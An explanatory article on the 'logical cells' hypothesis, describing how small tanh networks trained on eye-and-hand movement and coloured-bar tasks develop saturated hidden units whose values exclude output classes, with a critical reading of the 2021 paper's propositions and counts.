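# Logical cells: whether small neural networks learn all-or-nothing units that encode propositions

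## What the hypothesis says, and the terms it uses

Logical cells are units in an artificial neural network whose activity settles at one of two extreme values, so that an observer can read each value as a proposition. Jean-Claude Belfiore, Daniel Bennequin and Xavier Giraud described them in 2021, after training small networks on simple classification tasks and examining the units in the middle of those networks. In one task, the network receives simulated signals about a movement of the eye, the hand, or both together, and has to classify which of the three it was. After training, a unit in the middle of the network may stay near +1 for every hand movement and every combined movement, whatever the direction, but vary between positive and negative for eye movements. If this unit is near -1, the eye must have moved alone. An observer can therefore read -1 as "the eye moved alone", although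 the network only uses the value as a number in calculating its answer.

Beyond this observation, the hypothesis is that training produces many such units and that the network uses their values together as premises to reach its answer, much as a person solves a small puzzle by elimination.

*Logical Information Cells I* appeared online in August 2021 as a preprint, meaning it had not been through a journal's review. Of its three authors, Belfiore and Giraud worked only at Huawei's Paris laboratory, while Bennequin also worked in a university mathematics department. The work started from recordings of the motor areas of monkeys, but the experiments are also part of a more abstract project. Two months earlier, Belfiore and Bennequin (2021) had set out a theory of meaning in networks in *Topos and Stacks of Deep Neural Networks*, using topos theory, a branch of mathematics that connects geometry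 with logic. They describe that text as a mixture of analysis and conjecture, and they thank Giraud for the experiments that tied it to the behaviour of real networks. In their theory, a proposition becomes increasingly determined towards the last layer. A reader can judge the experiments without accepting any of this mathematics.

### Units, weights and saturation

d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, an account of how networks and logic connect, describe the basic step of a neural network. Each unit (they say "neuron", and the 2021 paper also says "cell") takes the values of the units that feed into it and multiplies each value by a weight, the strength of that connection. It adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's own value, or activity.

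In a feed-forward network, the units are arranged in layers and values pass through them in one direction only. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and any layers between them are called hidden layers. Neither the data nor the correct answer determines what a hidden unit should do, which is why researchers examine hidden units.

The fixed function in the hidden layers of the 2021 networks is the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh:

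tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

Tanh turns any sum into a number between -1 and +1. The curve is steep around zero and flattens further out: tanh(0.5) is 0.46, tanh(1.5) is 0.91 and tanh(3) is 0.995. For example, a unit might have two inputs with weights 3 and -2. If the inputs are 0.9 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 2.3 and the unit's value is 0.98. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is -1.5 and the value is -0.91. A unit is saturated when its value is close to -1 or +1. A saturated unit hardly reacts to small changes in its input, because the curve is nearly flat there.

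The 2021 paper describes cells that "fire" or "spike" at +1 or -1, meaning that their tanh value is close to +1 or -1. These terms come from biology and can mislead, because a biological spike is a brief electrical pulse and a neuron cannot fire negatively. The networks in the paper have no pulses and do not model time.

Training sets the network's weights. For each training example, a loss function compares the network's output with the correct answer and returns a number, the loss, which is larger when the output is worse. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and the training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this over many examples produces a network that mostly answers correctly. The loss depends only on the output, so it sets no target for any individual hidden unit.

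Some of the 2021 networks end in a linear readout, a final layer that only adds up weighted hidden activities, with no further tanh. A last rescaling turns the sums into probabilities. In these networks, any "deduction" between the last hidden layer and the answer must be a weighted sum.

### Propositions and exclusion

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. The eye-and-hand task has three basic propositions: Eye (only the eye moved), Hand (only the hand moved) and Both (both moved). These are the network's output classes. They are exclusive, meaning that no two can be true at once, and one of them is always true. "Eye or Hand" is true when either Eye or Hand is true. "Not Eye" is true when Eye is false, so it is equivalent to "Hand or Both".

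Combining three such classes with "and", "or" and "not" gives exactly eight different propositions, one for each subset of the classes. Two of them are useless because one is always true and the other is always false. Each of the other six corresponds to a single class or a pair of classes. The eight propositions together are the output algebra of the task. For n classes the algebra has 2ⁿ members, so a task with six classes has 64.

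The designer supplies the exclusiveness through the correct answers, and often also through the output layer. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that an output layer that selects a single class amounts to a list of logical rules, each stating that one class holds exactly when none of the others does.

A hidden unit's value can rule out a class by contraposition, the rule that "if P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q then not P". For example, if a unit is at +1 whenever the class is Eye, then when the unit is at -1, the class is not Eye. The 2021 paper relies on this step throughout. An exclusion is an inference from a unit's value to the falsity of a class. A logical cell is a hidden unit that saturates at one value for at least one output class, so that the opposite value counts against that class.

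An invented pair of units shows how exclusions combine:

| Class of the input | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | +1 | -1 |
| Hand | -1 | -1 |
| Both | either | +1 |

Unit A excludes Hand at +1 and Eye at -1. It never excludes Both, because combined movements can produce either value. Unit B excludes Both at -1, and excludes Eye and Hand at +1. When the input is a hand movement, A and B are both at -1, so A excludes Eye, B excludes Both, and only Hand remains. No single unit stands for Hand, but the observer can still identify it by elimination. The same procedure works for the other two classes, so A and B form a conclusive group, meaning a set of logical cells whose exclusions together leave only the correct class.

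Often only one of a unit's two values excludes any class. The unit described at the outset points to Eye when it is at -1, but at +1 it leaves all three classes open, because some eye movements also make it positive. The premises come from observation, so they hold for most inputs but perhaps not all. If a unit is near +1 for 95 of every 100 eye movements, a value of -1 is evidence against Eye but not proof.

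### Neurons as propositions by design

The idea that a neuron's activity amounts to a proposition is as old as the artificial neuron. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) assumed that a nerve cell either fires or does not, that it fires when a fixed number of its inputs are active, that a single active inhibitory input prevents it from firing, and that the wiring never changes. Under these assumptions, a neuron's firing at a given moment corresponds to the assertion that its proper stimulus occurred. *The Statistical Organization of Nervous Activity* gives the plainest version of the argument. If time is divided into steps of about a millisecond, a neuron carries one signal or none in each step, so a single true-or-false proposition describes it completely.

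McCulloch and Pitts proved that logical formulas referring to earlier moments can describe the behaviour of every network without loops. They also proved that one can build such a network to match any formula of this kind, provided the formula is false when all the input neurons are silent.

Their worked example is an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if the contact lasts longer. They wrote this as two formulas. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the previous two steps. They then built a network by working outwards from the innermost brackets of the formulas, with one small circuit for each "and", "or" and "and not".

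Each neuron in McCulloch and Pitts's network has its meaning because somebody wired it that way. They assumed that a neuron either fires or doesn't, and a constructed neuron fires if and only if its proposition is true. Learning plays little part in their account. They replaced a network that learns with an equivalent one whose connections stay fixed, and they warned that this formal equivalence does not explain what happens in the brain.

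Unlike the neurons in the 1943 networks, the tanh units in the 2021 hypothesis can take any value between -1 and +1, so two-valued behaviour has to be found in them. No one has assigned them a meaning. A logical cell's proposition is about which answer is correct, whereas a 1943 neuron's proposition is about the signals that reached it.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense provide a useful map of the ground between these two. Engineers can set the weights by hand so that a network implements a body of rules, or they can write the rules into the loss function and let training do the rest. They can also train on data alone and afterwards search the finished network for rules, a practice known as rule extraction. Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud belong with the last group. What they report finding would surprise many in the connectionist tradition, which regards the basic units of a network as "subsymbolic":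 a unit need not stand for anything that a person could put into words.

Researchers usually describe that contrast in terms of two kinds of code. In a local code, a single unit stands for one item. An output layer with one unit for Eye, one for Hand and one for Both is an example.

In a distributed code, a pattern over several units represents each item, and each unit helps represent several items. Three on-off units can represent eight items, as three binary digits do, and identifying an item requires reading all three. Units A and B resemble both kinds of code, since each carries a readable proposition but Hand appears only in their combination.

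### Five claims in one

"The network reasons logically" is too broad to test as a single claim. It contains at least five claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

- The response is all-or-nothing. For inputs of a given class, the unit's activity lies close to -1 or close to +1 and seldom in between.
- The response encodes a proposition. Which end the activity goes to depends on the output class, so that at least one of the two values excludes something.
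- The propositions jointly yield the answer. For each input, the exclusions available in a layer leave only the correct class.
- The network uses them. The weights after that layer turn the units' values into the output in a way that matches the exclusions.
- Nobody built this in. The pattern results from training on examples.

A unit can be all-or-nothing and still encode nothing about the classes. It may output +1 for every input, or it may switch between the two ends of its range according to the direction of the movement, regardless of whether the eye or the hand made it.

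Finding a proposition to attach to a unit is also not enough. D'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that without a principled rule for translating activity into logic, any network represents any body of knowledge one likes. The exclusion rule offers some protection. It ties each proposition to one unit, two values and a list of classes that the task fixed beforehand, so it can fail.

The widest gap is between propositions that would suffice for the answer and propositions that the network uses. The elimination above relies on the table, which an observer can compile by feeding in many inputs of known class and recording how each unit responds. The network has only its weights, and these could in principle rely on small differences in activity that the observer discards by rounding to +1 or -1. Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud recognise that their measure of a layer's logical information reflects an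 observer's point of view and does not show that the network uses that information, and they look to the weights for evidence of use.

The claim that nobody built the logic in is defensible if it means that training produces all-or-nothing units that encode propositions without anyone specifying them one by one, under conditions that favour this result and that the researchers selected partly for that reason. The researchers assigned no proposition to any hidden unit, and the loss functions they report do not reward saturation. But they chose tanh, which saturates at exactly two values, and tasks with a few exclusive answers. They also left one kind of input out of an experiment because including it mostly destroyed the logical behaviour, even though the network classified that input well.

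## The eye-and-hand experiment

### Neurons in the monkey premotor cortex

The task with the answers Eye, Hand and Both comes from an experiment on monkeys. In *Response Properties of Motor Equivalence Neurons of the Primate Premotor Cortex*, Neromyliotis and Moschovakis (2017) tested whether a single command in the brain could drive both the eyes and the hand. They recorded from the premotor cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that helps prepare movements. Two rhesus monkeys looked at targets on a screen, moved a cursor to them with a joystick, or did both. A dot at the centre of the screen turned red for an eye movement, purple for a hand movement and blue for both. The target then appeared in one of eight directions. After a delay, the dot changed to signal that the monkey should move, and the monkey received a drop of apple juice for a correct movement.

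Of the 525 neurons Neromyliotis and Moschovakis recorded, 180 fired a burst before and during movements, and 55 of these did so for all three kinds of movement. They called these 55 motor equivalence neurons, because such a neuron could encode where to move regardless of which body part moves. Each fired most for movements in one direction, its preferred direction. In 28 of the 55, the preferred direction was the same for the eyes and the hand. In the others, the two directions were more than 90 degrees apart. When the eyes and hand moved together, some of these neurons kept their preferred direction for the eyes, and others kept the one for the hand.

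A neuron with two different preferred directions carries information about which part of the body is moving. To measure how much, Neromyliotis and Moschovakis trained a small network on the recorded firing rates. It had 55 inputs, 50 hidden tanh units and one output unit for each possible answer. It identified what moved almost every time, and the direction more than 90% of the time. They then removed neurons from the input a few at a time, retraining the network each time. Removing neurons with a single preferred direction mainly made the network worse at identifying the direction, while removing those with two mainly made it worse at identifying what had moved.

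The following year, Neromyliotis and Moschovakis (2018), in *Response properties of saccade-related neurons of the post-arcuate premotor cortex*, described more selective neurons from the same region. Their "S" neurons fired for eye movements but not for hand movements alone. They also found a few neurons that could work as logic gates. The full classification is in Neromyliotis's doctoral thesis. Neromyliotis (2017), in *Involvement of the premotor cortex in saccade and forelimb movement generation*, distinguishes seven classes by the movements that produce a burst:

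| Class of neuron | Eye | Hand | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor equivalence | fires | fires | fires |
| S | fires | silent | fires |
| H | silent | fires | fires |
| xS | fires | silent | silent |
| xH | silent | fires | silent |
| XOR | fires | fires | silent |
| AND | silent | silent | fires |

These are all the possible patterns for a neuron that fires for at least one of the three. A burst from an S neuron rules out Hand, but silence rules out much less, because S neurons also have preferred directions and may stay silent during eye movements in other directions.

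According to *Logical Information Cells I* (Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud, 2021), Neromyliotis and Moschovakis proposed, based on anatomy and timing, that the motor equivalence neurons become active before the S neurons. Belfiore and his co-authors therefore ran an artificial experiment. They gave a network inputs that resembled motor equivalence neurons, trained it to identify what had moved, and looked for selective units in its hidden layers.

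### The artificial version

The inputs are simulated. Each of the 55 input units responds to a movement according to a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle, known as a von Mises curve:

φ(θ) = exp(κ cos(θ - μ)) / (2π I₀(κ))

Here θ is the direction of the movement and μ is the unit's preferred direction. The number κ sets how narrow the bell is, and I₀(κ) keeps the area under the curve at 1. Each unit has a separate μ for Eye, Hand and Both, which the paper abbreviates to E, H and EH. The value of κ is 1 for Eye, 2 for Hand and 1.5 for Both.

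A single input unit does not determine a movement's direction or class. If a unit has the same preferred direction for Eye and Hand, a value of 0.34 could come from an eye movement in exactly that direction or a hand movement about 37 degrees away, so the network has to combine several units to tell them apart. As in the monkeys, some units have the same preferred direction for all three classes. In the rest, the preferred directions for Eye and Hand are at right angles, and the one for Both is close to the Eye direction, close to the Hand direction, or different from either. Belfiore and colleagues prove that no two movements produce the same 55 values, so the inputs always contain enough information to identify the movement.

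The different widths of the bells provide another cue, which the paper does not discuss. By the formula, a unit's value peaks at 0.34 for Eye, 0.43 for Both and 0.52 for Hand. The preferred directions are evenly spaced around the circle for every class, so some unit is always near its peak, and the largest of the 55 values would be enough to identify the class. The actual inputs may have had a different scale, since the paper elsewhere treats a unit as active above 0.5, which an eye movement could never reach under this formula. If every bell had the same height, the total activity would differ between the classes instead, so either way the task does not require anything like elimination.

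Belfiore and colleagues also sketch a way to solve the task by hand. The method first estimates the direction from the units whose preferred directions agree, then treats each of the other units as on or off for that direction. For example, input unit 17 is on at 90 degrees for Eye and Hand but off for Both, so if the direction is 90 degrees and the unit is on, Both is false. A vote among such units gives the class. Belfiore and colleagues do not think the trained network works this way, but the sketch shows that a logical cell would add an exclusion that is valid for every direction, unlike unit 17's, which requires already knowing the direction.

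Each hidden unit computes tanh(4x), where x is the weighted sum of its inputs. Multiplying by 4 makes the curve steeper, so a sum of 0.5 already produces 0.96. Belfiore and colleagues chose the factor of 4 by trial, partly to make the units' values more discrete, so some of the all-or-nothing behaviour comes from the design. They also removed the biases, the constants that most networks add to each sum.

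The network has four output units. The first two give the coordinates of a point in a plane. The correct points for the three classes are (1, 0), (-1/2, √3/2) and (-1/2, -√3/2), which form an equilateral triangle, so no class lies between the other two. The network's answer is the class whose correct point is nearest. The other two outputs give the cosine and sine of the direction. The loss is the squared distance between the four outputs and their correct values. The hidden units therefore have to encode the direction as well as the class, and a unit whose value changes with direction may be helping to compute the direction outputs.

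### One hidden layer

The first network had a single hidden layer of 50 units. For each unit, Belfiore and colleagues plotted three curves, one per class, showing how its value changed with the direction of the movement. They then sorted the units by eye:

- In 35 units, two of the curves kept the same sign all the way round the circle, and the third crossed zero twice. The third curve belonged to Eye in 10 of them, to Hand in 12 and to Both in 13.
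- In five units, only one curve kept its sign.
- In five units, all three curves kept the same sign.
- In five units, all three curves changed sign.

The last ten units exclude nothing. The paper describes the constant curves as almost saturated, but it counts any curve whose sign doesn't change. This is a weaker condition, which a curve that stayed at +0.3 would also meet.

Suppose one of the 35 units is negative only for eye movements between 30 and 170 degrees. An eye movement at 100 degrees makes it negative, which leaves Eye as the only possible class. An eye movement at 250 degrees makes it positive, which rules out no class, so the observer needs another unit whose negative range includes 250 degrees. Belfiore and colleagues found from their plots that, for each class, the informative ranges of the units together covered the whole circle. They describe this as a mixture of geography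 and logic.

The paper also emphasises that the observer always deduced the correct answer and that the units never contradicted each other on real inputs. Both results follow largely from how the exclusions are defined. A negative value excludes Hand only if the unit is positive for every hand movement, so no hand movement can trigger that exclusion. The coverage could have failed, because some movements might have left two or three classes open, but according to the paper none did.

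### Two hidden layers

Next, Belfiore and colleagues added a second hidden layer of 25 units before the output. The network learned more easily, although they report that a network with one hidden layer could already reach the lowest error, about one in a hundred. The larger change was in the kinds of units in the last hidden layer.

Eight units were now "crossed", meaning they stayed near +1 for one class and near -1 for another, while the third class could produce either value. One unit was fully saturated, with a constant value for each of the three classes, though not the same value for all three. Seven units stayed at the same end for two classes, as before, and seven were constant for only one class. The remaining two had no clear interpretation, so 23 of the 25 units were logical cells.

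The paper gives an example of each type:

| Unit | Constant values | Excluded at +1 | Excluded at -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand -1 | Hand | nothing |
| 3 | Eye +1, Both +1 | nothing | Eye and Both |
| 5 (crossed) | Eye +1, Hand -1 | Hand | Eye |
| 21 (fully saturated) | Hand +1, Eye -1, Both -1 | Eye and Both | Hand |

Unit 1 is similar to an S neuron in the monkey, because a high value rules out Hand and a low value rules out nothing. Units 5 and 21 are more useful to an observer, because each rules out at least one class for every movement, whatever its value.

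Crossed units come in three types, depending on which class can produce either value. The paper calls them I, II and III:

| Unit | Eye | Hand | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | either | +1 | -1 |
| II | +1 | -1 | either |
| III | +1 | either | -1 |

Unit I therefore excludes Both at +1 and Hand at -1. Unit II excludes Hand at +1 and Eye at -1. Unit III excludes Both at +1 and Eye at -1. Three units with two values each have eight possible combinations:

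| Row | I | II | III | I excludes | II excludes | III excludes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Both | Hand | Both | Eye |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | -1 | Both | Hand | Eye | nothing |
| 3 | +1 | -1 | +1 | Both | Eye | Both | Hand |
| 4 | +1 | -1 | -1 | Both | Eye | Eye | Hand |
| 5 | -1 | +1 | +1 | Hand | Hand | Both | Eye |
| 6 | -1 | +1 | -1 | Hand | Hand | Eye | Both |
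| 7 | -1 | -1 | +1 | Hand | Eye | Both | nothing |
| 8 | -1 | -1 | -1 | Hand | Eye | Eye | Both |

Six of the eight rows leave exactly one class possible. In rows 2 and 7, the units contradict each other because together they exclude every class. This is the paper's Proposition 2, that the three values determine the answer whenever they are consistent.

Proposition 3 works in the other direction, from the movement to the values. An eye movement puts units II and III at +1, while unit I can have either value. This gives row 1 or row 5, and both leave only Eye. A hand movement puts unit I at +1 and unit II at -1, which gives row 3 or row 4, and both leave only Hand. A combined movement puts units I and III at -1, which gives row 6 or row 8, and both leave only Both. No movement produces row 2 or row 7. The three units therefore form a conclusive group, provided each unit keeps its constant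 values for every direction.

No two of these units would be enough. With only units I and II, for instance, an eye movement can put unit I at -1 and unit II at +1. Each value excludes Hand, so Eye and Both remain possible.

The trained layer contained two units of type I, three of type II and three of type III. An observer could therefore deduce the answer from any of 18 groups of three, made up of one unit of each type. The older kind of unit was still present, and in five of the seven units with two classes at the same end, the informative range covered half the circle.

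### Three hidden layers, and an error in Proposition 4

When the network had a third hidden layer, also of 25 units, its last hidden layer contained 11 crossed units: one of type I, five of type II and five of type III. Another seven units were fully saturated; two separated Eye from the other classes, three separated Hand and two separated Both. One unit was obscure. The text does not describe the remaining six, but it reports that no unit in the layer was of the older, direction-dependent kind.

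Proposition 5 concerns three fully saturated units, one for each class. Each is at +1 for its own class and at -1 for the other two, so any movement puts exactly one of them at +1, and that unit identifies the class. These units are close to a local code for the three answers, which leaves very little to deduce.

Proposition 4, on combining crossed units with fully saturated ones, appears to contain a mistake. It introduces units IV and V. For unit IV, +1 implies Eye and -1 implies Hand or Both. For unit V, +1 implies Both and -1 implies Eye or Hand. Belfiore and colleagues argue that units I, IV and V cannot always identify a hand movement, because nobody can predict the values of IV and V. They conclude that the observer needs all four of units I, II, IV and V.

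But contraposition does predict those values. If +1 on unit IV implies Eye, then a movement that is not Eye cannot put the unit at +1. A unit with only two values must then be at -1. The same reasoning puts unit V at -1 for a hand movement. The complete table for the pair is short:

| Class of the input | Unit IV | Unit V | Excluded by IV | Excluded by V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | +1 | -1 | Hand and Both | Both |
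| Hand | -1 | -1 | Eye | Both |
| Both | -1 | +1 | Eye | Eye and Hand |

Only the correct class remains in every row, so units IV and V are conclusive on their own. The paper uses this step one page later, in the proof of Proposition 5. Two of that proposition's three units have the same definitions as IV and V, and the proof derives their values for the other classes "by contraposition". Allowing IV and V to take values between the two ends could save Proposition 4, but then the proof of Proposition 5 would fail.

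The group of units I, II and V in Proposition 4 is also conclusive, contrary to the text. A hand movement puts unit I at +1, which excludes Both, and unit II at -1, which excludes Eye. The printed table for this group also wrongly lists Both as the conclusion when all three units are at +1. Unit I excludes Both at that value, so the correct entry is a contradiction.

Correcting the proposition helps the hypothesis, because it shows that an observer needs fewer units. The network with three hidden layers contained 16 pairs of fully saturated units that separate different classes, and each of those pairs is enough to identify the class. Even the network with two hidden layers had conclusive pairs. Its unit 21 is at +1 only for Hand. When it is at -1, the class is Eye or Both, and any type III unit distinguishes those two. The invented units A and B, used earlier to explain exclusions, have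 the same structure with the classes swapped.

### Deeper and wider networks

Belfiore and colleagues then went back to two hidden layers and doubled the second from 25 units to 50. They write that the logical functioning "collapses". Setting their counts side by side shows what changed:

| Units in the last hidden layer | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Two, with the second widened | Three hidden layers |
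|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Crossed | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Fully saturated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Two classes at the same end, third varies | 35 | 7 | 17 | 0 |
| One constant class | 5 | 7 | 26 | not given |
| Uninformative, unclear or not described | 10 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Nearly all units in the widened network are still logical cells. Of the 50 units, 48 exclude something at one of their values, a slightly higher share than the 23 of 25 in the original network. But fewer units are crossed or fully saturated, the types that always exclude at least one class. These made up 9 of 25 units in the original layer, 5 of 50 in the widened one, and 18 of 25 with three hidden layers.

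An observer of the widened network might still be able to deduce the answer. Two of its three crossed units were of the same type, so the three do not form a group of types I, II and III. But if its two fully saturated units separate different classes, they are a conclusive pair by the argument above. The paper does not say which classes they separate.

From these comparisons, Belfiore and colleagues report as an experimental result that, for a similar number of weights, adding a layer greatly increases the logical functioning, while adding units to a layer reduces it. The number of weights has to be similar because otherwise the size of the network could explain the difference. They count 5,450 weights in the widened network and 4,725 in the deeper one, which has hidden layers of 50, 25 and 25 units according to the text. The paper's table of network sizes instead lists 55, 50 and 25 units,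 which would give the deeper network 7,125 weights, about 30% more than the widened one. If the table is right, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the deeper network was also larger.

Belfiore and colleagues also give only one set of counts for each design and do not report repeated runs. Training usually starts from random weights, so training the same design twice can produce different hidden units. Neromyliotis and Moschovakis reshuffled their initial weights ten times to avoid depending on one unlucky start. Belfiore and colleagues thank three colleagues for confirming the preliminary results with their own experiments, but give no figures from those experiments. Chance seems an unlikely explanation for the large rise from no crossed or fully saturated units among 50 to 18 among 25, but it could much more easily explain the difference between eight crossed units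 and three.

They suggest that the widened network may have overfitted, learning peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones, but say this cannot be the whole explanation because the two networks have a similar number of weights. They had not yet compared the networks on new movements, which would have helped test this explanation. Both networks succeeded at the task, and the researchers say openly that they prefer the deeper one because people can understand it.

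### Coding the classes on a line

The last variation changed how the output represents the classes. Belfiore and colleagues replaced the two output units and their triangle of targets with a single unit, whose target was -1 for Eye, 0 for Hand and +1 for Both. This placed Hand between the other two classes.

In the network with one hidden layer of 50 units, 18 units had two classes at the same end. The third class, which varied, was Eye in 10 of these units and Both in 8, but never Hand. Another 10 units had one constant class, which was Eye in 8 and Both in 2, again never Hand. Of the remaining 22 units, half had all three classes at the same end and half had no constant class.

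From these counts, we can work out what an observer could learn during a hand movement. The 18 units don't help, because they always take the value that excludes nothing during hand movements. The eight units with a constant value for Eye can exclude Eye, but only for some directions. Only two units can exclude Both, and they too can do so only for some directions. Unless those two together cover every direction, the observer can't tell Hand from Both during some hand movements. Belfiore and colleagues found it hard to recover Hand from this layer, either directly or indirectly.

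A second hidden layer of 25 units did not solve the problem. It contained one fully saturated unit, three crossed units, eight with two classes at the same end and eleven with one constant class. That makes 23 logical cells out of 25, as many as in the network with the triangular code, so the number of logical cells alone is not enough to tell whether they are conclusive. The crossed units had Eye and Both at opposite ends, while Hand could produce either value, so each unit could only narrow a hand movement down to Hand and one other class. According to the paper, the class could not be deduced even from all 25 units together.

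Belfiore and colleagues attribute the missing cells to the lost symmetry between the three classes. The network still classified movements very well, including hand movements, and they acknowledge that what they see in the layers does not explain how it works in this case. Information about Hand must have reached the output in some form that the exclusions do not capture. High accuracy on this task therefore does not require a conclusive group of logical cells.

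## The coloured-bar experiments

In their next experiments, Belfiore and colleagues had the network classify a red bar and a green bar, placed on a line or a circle, as disjoint, partly overlapping or nested. A logician would define these answers with quantifiers, the expressions "for every" and "there is", whereas the answers in the eye-and-hand task are plain labels. The researchers wanted to know whether logical cells would appear here too, and whether an observer could again deduce the answer from them.

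### The task and the network

In the first version, the red bar is about 5 units long and the green bar about 3, on a line or circle of 18 units. The green bar can therefore lie inside the red one, but never the reverse. Let R(x) mean that the red bar covers point x, and G(x) that the green bar does. The three classes are:

| Class | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D (disjoint) | ∀x ¬(R(x) ∧ G(x)) | No point is both red and green |
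| II (nested) | ∀x (G(x) ⇒ R(x)) | Every green point is also red |
| IO (partly overlapping) | ∃x (G(x) ∧ R(x)) ∧ ∃y (G(y) ∧ ¬R(y)) | Some green point is red and some green point is not |

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if ... then". The first half of the IO formula negates D and the second half negates II, so IO is the same as "neither D nor II".

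The network can solve the task without anything like quantifiers. The researchers divided the line or circle into about 100 points, so "for every x" is just shorthand for about 100 statements joined by "and". The bars' lengths are also fixed, so the distance between their centres determines the class. With lengths of 5 and 3, the bars are nested if their centres are at most 1 unit apart, disjoint if they are at least 4 units apart, and partly overlapping in between. If every position on the circle is equally likely, about 56% of images are D, 33% are IO and 11% are II. We calculated these percentages ourselves, but they are consistent with the paper's description of D as the most frequent class and II as by far the rarest.

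The input layer has 55 sensors for each colour. Each sensor responds most strongly to its colour at one position, and less strongly further away. The researchers also tried sensors that give a negative response when the colour just misses them, as a contrast detector would, but the simple ones worked better. The first two hidden layers have 55 and 50 units, and the third, if there is one, has 25. Each unit computes tanh(Cx), with C equal to 1 or 2, and has no bias. Setting C to 2 always gave better results.

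The output layer is a linear readout with one unit per class, whose outputs are rescaled into probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy, -log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The triangular output code was enough to produce logical cells in the eye-and-hand task but not here, and Belfiore and colleagues report that all their results with the bars depend on the cross-entropy.

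They plotted each unit's activity on a square, with the position of the red bar's centre along one side and the green bar's along the other. These two positions describe an image completely, so the square covers every possible image. Nested images form a stripe along the diagonal, partly overlapping ones form a stripe on either side of it, and disjoint ones fill the rest. Belfiore and colleagues call a unit "type D" if it stays at one end of its range for D and at the other end for IO and II, and they define types II and IO in the same way. Units of all three types are fully saturated, so each value always excludes at least one class.

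### From waves to steps

The maps were too noisy to read with one hidden layer, but with two, the networks on the circle developed something like a Fourier analysis, which builds a complicated curve by adding up simple waves. The activity of a unit in the first hidden layer rises and falls smoothly as a bar moves round the circle, peaking one, two or three times per circuit depending on the unit. Units in the second hidden layer respond instead to the difference between the two bars' positions. This difference is more closely related to the class than the individual positions are, because rotating both bars together changes their positions but not their class.

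The second layer of this network also contained units for all three classes. A third hidden layer changed the result:

| Network | Units in the last hidden layer | Type D | Type II | Type IO | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, two hidden layers | 50 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Circle, two hidden layers, second one narrower | 25 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| Circle, three hidden layers | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
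| Line, two hidden layers | 50 | 21 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| Line, three hidden layers | 25 | 15 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The published counts in the last two rows are each off by one, giving 49 units for a layer of 50 and 26 for a layer of 25. These errors are too small to affect the pattern. In the circular network with three hidden layers, the waves disappeared from the last layer, which had no IO units. The layer before it also had no IO units, but contained 26 units of type D and 24 of type II.

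The number of units for each class does not follow the frequency of the class. Nested images are the rarest, yet type II units are nearly as common as type D units. The second most frequent class has no dedicated units in three of the five networks.

On the line, "Fourier analysis" describes something much more limited. A line's only symmetry is reflection about its midpoint, and the researchers classed units by whether their curves were symmetric or antisymmetric under that reflection. A curve can be either without resembling a wave. When the network had two hidden layers, they sorted 50 first-layer units this way, 32 as symmetric and 18 as asymmetric.

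The importance of depth depends on whether one counts units that have a type or requires their values to be fully quantised. With two hidden layers, 48 of the 50 units in the circular network's last layer already had a type. The third layer made the values sharper, which Belfiore and colleagues describe as a change from "almost discretized" to fully quantised, without giving figures for the difference. Yet the paper's abstract describes three hidden layers as necessary and sufficient for the logical behaviour, and Belfiore and Bennequin conclude from these experiments that this behaviour appears only in sufficiently deep networks.

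The third layer did not reduce the error, which stayed around 1%. The researchers attribute this error to sensors too coarse to distinguish the classes when the ends of the bars nearly meet. Their accounts of the shallower networks conflict. In the introduction, they state that one hidden layer reaches the minimum error of about 1%, but in the description of the experiment they report a dramatic improvement from one hidden layer to two.

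### How two types of unit settle three classes

An observer can find the class from any type D unit together with any type II unit. Suppose that each is at +1 for its own class. The paper lists the pairs of values for D, II and IO as (+1, -1), (-1, -1) and (-1, -1), which would make II and IO indistinguishable. This is a misprint, because a type II unit is at +1 for II by definition. The correct values are:

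| Class of the image | Type D unit | Type II unit | What the two values exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | +1 | -1 | IO and II |
| IO | -1 | -1 | D and II |
| II | -1 | +1 | D and IO |

Units IV and V from the eye-and-hand experiment form the same kind of pair, with Hand in place of IO. Only IO requires both units, because a single unit at +1 determines the class. The last layer of the circular network has 15 units of one type and 10 of the other, which gives 150 such pairs.

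The linear readout does not need an IO unit either. For example, its IO output could be the negative of the two units' sum, which would be +2 for IO and 0 for the other two classes.

### Why no unit singles out partial overlap

Belfiore and colleagues attribute the lack of IO units to the complexity of the formula. D and II each need one quantifier, but IO needs two, so a unit for IO would have to compute a function that is harder to represent. They describe the network's treatment of IO as indirect reasoning.

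The shallower network on the circle counts against this explanation, because it had 13 IO units, and 11 of 25 when its second layer was narrower. If IO were simply too complex, a deeper network should find it easier. The researchers attribute these units to the waves, because a wave with three crests approximates IO well. On a circle 18 units around, such a wave can be high when the bars' centres are 1.5 to 4.5 units apart, close to the true range of 1 to 4. It is also high when the bars are on opposite sides of the circle, so a real IO unit would have to combine it with other waves to remove that crest.

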